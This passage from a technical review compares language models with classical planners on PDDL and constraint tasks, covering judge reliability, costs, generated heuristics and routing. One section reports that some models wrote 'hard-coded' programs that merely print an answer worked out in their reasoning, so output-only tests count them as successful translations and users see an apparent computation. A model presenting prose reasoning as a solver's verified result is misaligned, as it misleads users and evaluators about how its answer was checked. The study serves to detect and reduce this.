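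La Malfa and colleagues conclude that PDDL helps with long action sequences but not with constraint problems, though their own results only partly support this. They describe Childsnack as closer to a constraint problem, yet the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score there from 5.2% to 53.3%. It also raised GPT-5-mini's score on the meeting-friends task from 24% to 53.3%.

### A language model as the judge

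GPT-5-mini graded the answers in these tests, including its own, by comparing each plan with a reference answer in English. This falls short of the independent, sound validator that Katz and colleagues ask for, although the PDDL files that come with PlanBench would have allowed one.

La Malfa and colleagues had the judge mark the same GPT-5.4 answers three times to measure its reliability. The share it accepted varied by up to 12 points for direct answers (6.8 on average) and up to 10 for the pipeline (3.7 on average). Even when its marks are consistent, the judge may reject good answers to some calendar tasks, because these have several valid solutions but only one reference answer.

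Errors of this size can't explain GPT-5.4's gains of 50 to 93 points on PlanBench, but they could easily explain its differences of two to four points on the scheduling and travel tasks. Those smaller differences therefore don't show whether the pipeline helped or hurt.

The pipeline uses a real validator during repair. According to the formal description of the loop in *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that trains a small model to choose the repairs, the validator checks each plan against the language model's own PDDL files. Researchers therefore can't use its verdicts as a success rate.

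### Translators that solve the task themselves

Reasoning models asked to translate a task often search for a solution as well, although the case for translation assumes that they leave the search to a solver. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.8 27B, along with the programs that followed them. Three of the four kinds of task came from the earlier constraint study, and the fourth, Blocksworld, replaced trip planning. The models translated Blocksworld into PDDL or Python and the other tasks into Z3 or Python.

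The researchers call a passage solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns in the task. When a model translates P1, the five-block task, deciding which predicates the domain needs is part of the translation, but working out that b4 has to go on the table before b2 can move is solver-like, because the planner would find that out anyway. Another language model labelled the passages, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

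Solver-like passages appeared in 85% of the traces, and 77% of all traces contained a complete answer before the model had written its program. Most programs searched for a solution without using this answer, which made the earlier work redundant. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace.

| Type of program | What it does | Number | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
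|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | prints the answer from the trace | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | computes an answer but takes some decisions from the trace | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | searches in an order or with a preference that leads to the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

One hard-coded program was for a task about meeting a friend in San Francisco. In its trace, GPT-OSS worked out when to leave, how long the journey takes and when the meeting ends. The program only prints four finished sentences. The itinerary happens to be correct, so a test that checks only the output counts this as a successful translation.

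A solver guarantees that its answer satisfies the constraints it receives. The program about Robert gives it no constraints and starts no search, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The language model worked out the answer in prose, just as in direct planning, but to the user it looks as if a program had computed it. If the model miscalculated a travel time, no later step can catch the mistake, which is why none of the 19 hard-coded programs with a wrong answer in the trace was correct.

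If the program a model writes already fixes part of the plan, the solver's guarantee of a complete search covers only the choices left open. Suppose the model's trace puts the visit to Barbara before the visit to Robert, and the program fixes that order. The solver can still find times that work for this order, but it doesn't search the opposite one. It might report that no schedule exists when one does, or miss a schedule that includes another friend.

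Independent programs recovered from a wrong answer in the trace in only about a third of cases. In 37 of the 84 cases, they computed the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the task before it started either the trace or the program, in which case a new search would not help because the constraints would still be wrong.

### How far this applies to PDDL

Solver-like behaviour was much rarer when the models wrote PDDL for Blocksworld. It appeared in 51% of those traces and made up 4% of their text on average. For GPT-OSS and Qwen, which used both languages on the same Blocksworld tasks, the solver-like share was 16 percentage points higher in Python. This is because a Python program has to include a search method, which leads the model to reason about the search, while a PDDL model is passed to a planner that does the search itself.

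The two prompts also differed in that the PDDL prompt included a reference problem file with the initial state and goal, but not any extra constraints the task imposed. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues note that this difference may account for part of the gap.

GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hard-coded programs in Python rather than PDDL, 40 for meeting friends and seven for Blocksworld. PDDL has no command that prints a finished plan, so hard-coding one is difficult. A few PDDL translations were still partly hard-coded. Some of this was necessary because PDDL couldn't express certain numerical constraints directly, so the model had to work out their consequences first.

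The amount of solver-like text had no detectable effect on whether the program was correct. Among answers to the same task, ten more percentage points of such text changed accuracy by 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). Thinking through the answer therefore seems neither to help nor to hurt the translation in general, although copying a wrong answer does hurt it.

Warning the model against solving the task reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values from the model worked far better. The prompt replaces each name, time and duration with a placeholder such as T1, and the program receives the real values only when it runs. The placeholders are numbered in random order, so T1 isn't necessarily earlier than T2. The model can still write that a meeting must fit between T3 and T5, but it can't work out when that is.

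Placeholders removed 97% of the solver-like text, and accuracy didn't fall. They also rule out hard-coded answers, since the model is never given the values it would need. The researchers tested placeholders with GPT-OSS and Qwen on tasks about calendars and meeting friends, but not on PDDL. PDDL's division into two files offers a similar safeguard if the model writes the domain file from the rules alone, before it is given any particular task, because it then has no answer to build into the file.

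### Why the results differ

The comparisons below all started from English descriptions, but they differed in how much help the translator had.

| Comparison | Help for the translator | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4 | domain file and worked example from a person | translation |
| Huang and Zhang, Blocksworld | names and arguments of the actions | translation for GPT-4o and o1-preview, direct for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini |
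| Huang and Zhang, Barman | names and arguments of the actions | direct |
| Amonkar and colleagues, four constraint tasks | up to five revisions | direct in about two thirds of pairings |
| La Malfa and colleagues, PlanBench | up to four rounds with repair | translation for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, no difference for Gemini 3 Flash |
| PDDLCoder with DeepSeek V4 Flash | up to 50 rounds with checkers, a planner and a critic | translation |

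Whether translation helps depends largely on how well the model already plans directly. GPT-4o solved a third of the natural Blocksworld tasks directly, and translation nearly doubled its score. DeepSeek R1 solved 91% directly and scored ten points lower with translation. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve on PlanBench, so those tasks can't show whether a planner would help it on harder ones. Translation can still help a model with a high direct score, as it did on natural Blocksworld, where it raised o1-preview's score from 82% to 91%.

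Translation can still do worse than direct planning when direct planning is weak, because the model also has to describe the task correctly. In Barman, DeepSeek R1 failed 78 of 100 tasks directly and 98 by translation. For translation, it had to define twelve actions without feedback, and the planner could not use faulty rules. Translation did best when a person supplied the domain file, the description stated every condition, or the system could repair its files repeatedly. Repair also makes the comparison less even. PDDLCoder, for instance, beat direct planning only when it had a critic and could choose its tools freely.

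The constraint study had different tasks from the others as well as different results. Its models often wrote Python and so had to write the search themselves, which removes one of the main advantages of using a classical planner. Translation also got worse as problems grew, and the same could happen with PDDL because longer problem files leave more room for mistakes. The study doesn't show that direct planning would overtake translation on large classical tasks.

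Translation should help most on those tasks. GPT-5 did worse than LAMA in Miconic, the lift domain, so it might gain by translating such tasks for a planner. It would first have to write an accurate file for a building with hundreds of passengers, working from an English description of each one's starting floor and destination. None of the comparisons here tested a 2026 model on classical tasks of that size with equal attempts for both methods and a validator that checked the plans against the true files.

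## Computing cost, plan quality and choosing a method per task

GPT-5 solved 205 competition tasks and the planner LAMA solved 204, but they needed very different hardware. Corrêa and colleagues ran each planner on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and planners typically finish within seconds on that hardware. DeepSeek R1, which solved 157 tasks, has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The researchers report that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

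The memory figures exaggerate the gap for a single task, because a provider's GPUs serve many users at once. But a model has to run once for every token it writes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a trace that long costs about 66 cents, even if it doesn't produce a valid plan.

### What o1 cost in 2024

Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024 that running 100 PlanBench tasks cost them $42.12 with o1-preview, $3.69 with o1-mini, $1.70 with Claude 3 Opus and $0.65 with GPT-4o. OpenAI charged the same rate for o1's hidden reasoning tokens as for visible output, and users couldn't limit how many the model wrote. o1 took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task, while Fast Downward needed 0.12 seconds on a personal computer.

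Adding a verifier loop multiplied the total cost by two to six. It also solved more tasks, so the cost per solved task changed much less. The table gives o1-preview's total cost for each test set and, in brackets, the cost per solved task, calculated from the reported success rates.

| Test set | o1-preview alone | o1-preview in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110 tasks) | $52.12 ($2.00) | $139.36 ($1.29) |
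| Sokoban (55) | $42.89 ($6.13) | $203.38 ($8.47) |
| Graph colouring (50) | $26.65 ($0.83) | $56.16 ($1.19) |
| TravelPlanner (180) | $68.21 ($3.79) | $431.75 ($3.69) |
| Routes through ten cities (200) | $131.26 ($16.41) | $535.49 ($17.27) |

In hard Blocksworld, the loop cut the cost per solved task by about a third, because most of the spending on o1-preview alone went to plans that failed.

A cheap model with a verifier can also compete with a more expensive one. On the calendar tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds with the verifier, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

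These prices are two years old, and token prices and trace lengths have changed since. The comparison with Fast Downward is less likely to be out of date, because a planner still costs almost nothing to run on tasks this small.

### Tokens for translating and for solving

A model that leaves the search to a solver should need less reasoning. In Amonkar and colleagues' study of constraint problems, the reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning tokens when they translated a task than when they solved it themselves, except for Qwen3 on the logic puzzles. Translating into Python took fewer tokens than translating into Z3 code.

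The saving would have been larger if the models had only translated the task. In a hand-labelled sample of 160 traces, the models used on average more than 1.5 times as many tokens trying to solve the task as they did reasoning about the code.

Repairs can cancel the saving in tokens. If a translation takes half as many tokens as a direct answer, the translation and two revisions of the same length take more tokens than the direct answer. The constraint study allowed five revisions.

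### One-time and recurring costs

A system like LLM+P reuses one domain file whatever the task's size, but it needs a new problem file for each task, and the length of that file grows with the number of objects. A Blocksworld problem file needs roughly one or two facts per block. The largest Floortile competition task has 899 tiles. If they form a grid of 29 by 31, there are 1,738 pairs of neighbouring tiles, and the problem file needs at least one fact for each pair.

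Let F be the one-time cost of the domain file and c the cost of translating and solving one task. Over n tasks, the average cost per task is

F/n + c

If direct planning costs d per task, translation becomes cheaper once n exceeds F/(d − c).

Suppose an expert charges $100 to write and check the domain file, each translation costs one cent, and direct planning costs 42 cents, the figure for o1-preview.

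| Number of tasks | Direct planning, per task | Translation, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.42 | $100.01 |
| 10 | $0.42 | $10.01 |
| 100 | $0.42 | $1.01 |
| 1,000 | $0.42 | $0.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.42 | $0.02 |

Translation becomes cheaper after 244 tasks. If direct planning cost only four cents a task, about what o1-mini cost, translation would become cheaper only after more than 3,300 tasks. If someone has already written the domain file, translation is cheaper from the first task. The example ignores the cost of failed plans, which could easily exceed the cost of tokens.

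### Heuristics written by a language model

A language model can also be used once per domain, to write code that helps a planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write the heuristic that guides the planner's search.

1. The prompt gives the model the domain file, two example tasks, heuristics for two other domains and parts of the planner's code, and asks for a Python function.
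2. The researchers send the same prompt 25 times and collect 25 candidates.
3. They run each candidate on 99 training tasks, with five minutes per task, and keep the one that solves the most.
4. A planner uses this heuristic for every later task in the domain, with no further calls to the model.

The planner still applies the actions and checks their preconditions, so a bad heuristic can't produce an invalid plan. It can only slow the search or keep it from finding a plan.

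DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds one for each misplaced block, plus two for every block on top of it. In P1, the five-block task, the goal specifies what b1, b3 and b4 must stand on, and all three are misplaced. They have four, one and two blocks above them, so the heuristic's estimate is 9 + 3 + 5 = 17, while the shortest plan has 12 actions. This overestimate does little harm in a greedy search, which uses the estimates only to decide which state to explore next.

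The researchers tested the heuristics on 720 tasks from the eight competition domains, using Pyperplan, a planner written in Python for teaching. The table compares DeepSeek R1's heuristics with FF, a standard heuristic that ignores delete effects. The last column shows how DeepSeek R1 did when it planned directly in the later competition study, for which the researchers generated different tasks in the same range of sizes.

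| Domain | FF heuristic | DeepSeek R1's heuristic | DeepSeek R1 directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27% | 73% | 42% |
| Childsnack | 19% | 24% | 73% |
| Floortile | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Miconic | 82% | 100% | 60% |
| Rovers | 31% | 36% | 20% |
| Sokoban | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Spanner | 33% | 78% | 84% |
| Transport | 32% | 66% | 36% |
| All eight | 34% | 52% | 44% |

DeepSeek R1 therefore solved a larger share of tasks by writing one heuristic per domain than by writing every plan itself. The main exception is Childsnack, where direct planning did far better. In Miconic, the lift domain, the heuristic solved every task, while DeepSeek R1 failed 40% of them when it wrote the plans itself. This fits the earlier suggestion that long plans cause many of the failures there.

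The heuristics solved 373 tasks in total. The best of six traditional heuristics in Fast Downward solved 324, although Fast Downward is written in C++ and runs much faster than Pyperplan. A specialised method that learns a heuristic from training tasks solved 371.

Generating all 25 candidate heuristics for a domain with DeepSeek R1 took five to seven hours and cost about 77 cents, which is less than a cent for each of the domain's 90 test tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash took about five minutes and cost about nine cents, and its heuristics solved 296 tasks.

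*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks that are hard to write in PDDL. It represents both the task and the heuristic in Rust, an ordinary programming language, while the search algorithm remains sound. The method often matched the best planners for tasks with numerical quantities.

### Programs that solve a whole domain

Some domains need no search, because a simple rule solves every task. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write such a rule as a Python program. GPT-4 first summarised the domain, then described a strategy that uses no search, and then wrote the code. The researchers ran the program on up to ten training tasks. If it crashed, ran too long or returned an invalid plan, they sent GPT-4 the error message, up to four times.

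They repeated this ten times for each of seven domains and tested every program on 30 larger tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

| Domain | Full method | No error messages | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% |
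| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Nearly every program either solved all its training tasks and all the test tasks, or failed in training and solved no test tasks. The 60% average in Heavy, where items must be packed into a box in order of weight, therefore means that about six of ten attempts produced a working program. A user could restart until a program passes the training tasks and keep that one.

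In Spanner, GPT-4's strategy was usually to collect all the spanners and then tighten the nuts, but it treated the one-way path as if the worker could walk back along it. In Miconic, its strategies often failed to account for tasks with several buildings, each with its own lift. The PDDL represents the separate buildings only indirectly, by listing which floors are above others.

The successful programs ran much faster than LAMA, and the gap grew with task size. A planner has to list the possible actions before it searches, while these programs produce a plan directly from the task.

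But a program that passes 30 tests may still fail on the next task. Proving that it solves every task requires a definition of the domain's intended set of tasks, and *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) points out that PDDL has no way to specify that set. For instance, the files for Spanner allow paths in any direction, and only the example tasks show that the path is one-way. In practice, VAL can still check each plan, and the user can fall back on a planner if the program fails. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) extends the method of Silver and colleagues by refining the strategy as well as the code.

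No simple program can solve a domain like Sokoban, so it is better to generate a heuristic. GPT-4 correctly identified this problem in Sokoban, though it may have been repeating a well-known fact, but failed to identify it in Slitherlink, a logic puzzle.

### Plan quality

A valid plan can still be wasteful. In the robot experiment by Liu and colleagues, delivering the bottle alone costs 20. When the robot must also throw away the soup can, the planner's plan costs 22 and GPT-4's costs 31. A validator would accept both plans. Finding a cheaper plan is enough to show that 31 is too much, but showing that 22 is the minimum requires ruling out every cheaper plan, which is what an optimal planner does.

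Proving that a plan is optimal can take much longer than finding one, as the optimal planner's timeouts in LLM+P showed. LAMA is often a reasonable compromise, since it keeps looking for better plans until time runs out.

Direct planning offers no such proof, and Corrêa and colleagues know of no method in which a language model alone guarantees a least-cost plan. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans can be longer than necessary because, as its traces show, it often starts by putting every block on the table. This is the simple method that takes two extra actions for P1, and it never takes more than twice the minimum number of actions.

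GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. Researchers have seen long plans as impressive evidence of reliability, but a plan's length doesn't show whether a shorter one exists.

Generated heuristics don't guarantee short plans either. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's heuristics consistently led to shorter plans than FF in Blocksworld. In Miconic, they led to longer plans than FF as tasks got larger. Several of these plans had up to 1,500 steps, while none of FF's had more than 800.

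### Choosing between a model and a planner

A router is a program that chooses between a language model and a planner for each task. It usually estimates how hard the task is and sends easy tasks to the model. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues compared several difficulty estimates, using Qwen 2.5-72B as the model.

They first measured how well each estimate ranks tasks by the length of the shortest plan, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A traditional heuristic that ignores delete effects scored highest, at 0.93. ARC, a neural network they built for this purpose, scored only 0.40.

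They then used three of the estimates for routing. The first version of the router used only the estimate. For the second version, they adjusted the router's threshold using 140 results showing which tasks in the domain Qwen could solve. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after this calibration.

| Estimate | Ranking score | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
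| Number of goals | 0.80 | 64 → 64 | 23 → 59 | 64 → 64 |
| Number of objects | 0.66 | 64 → 86 | 32 → 77 | 64 → 85 |
| ARC | 0.40 | 73 → 99 | 50 → 99 | 65 → 100 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that routing depends more on calibration to the particular model than on the choice of estimate, but the results only partly support this. The estimate that ranked tasks by difficulty least accurately gave the best routing, so accurate ranking isn't enough. But calibration didn't help the goal-count estimate in two domains, and results after calibration still ranged from 59% to 100% depending on the estimate.

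The experiment also can't show that routing is worthwhile. The planner solved every task, so a router that never used the model would have scored 100%. In Logistics, Qwen solved almost nothing, so a router that scored 99% must have sent nearly every task to the planner. The study didn't measure time or cost, and saving these would be the main reason to avoid the planner. It also seems to have used some test tasks for calibration, since each domain had only 200 tasks but the calibration and test sets total 240.

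Routing helps more when each method solves tasks the other can't. In the competition study, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the planner Scorpion Maidu in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and Maidu did better in the other four domains. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone.

That choice relies on hindsight, but a user with PDDL files doesn't have to predict which method will work. Running both on every task would solve at least 279 of the 360, and VAL can check which plans are valid. Running the planner first and calling the model only for unsolved tasks would take less computation. Maidu left 126 tasks unsolved with a limit of half an hour per task. When planners succeed, they typically finish within seconds, so a much shorter limit would probably leave few more tasks unsolved.
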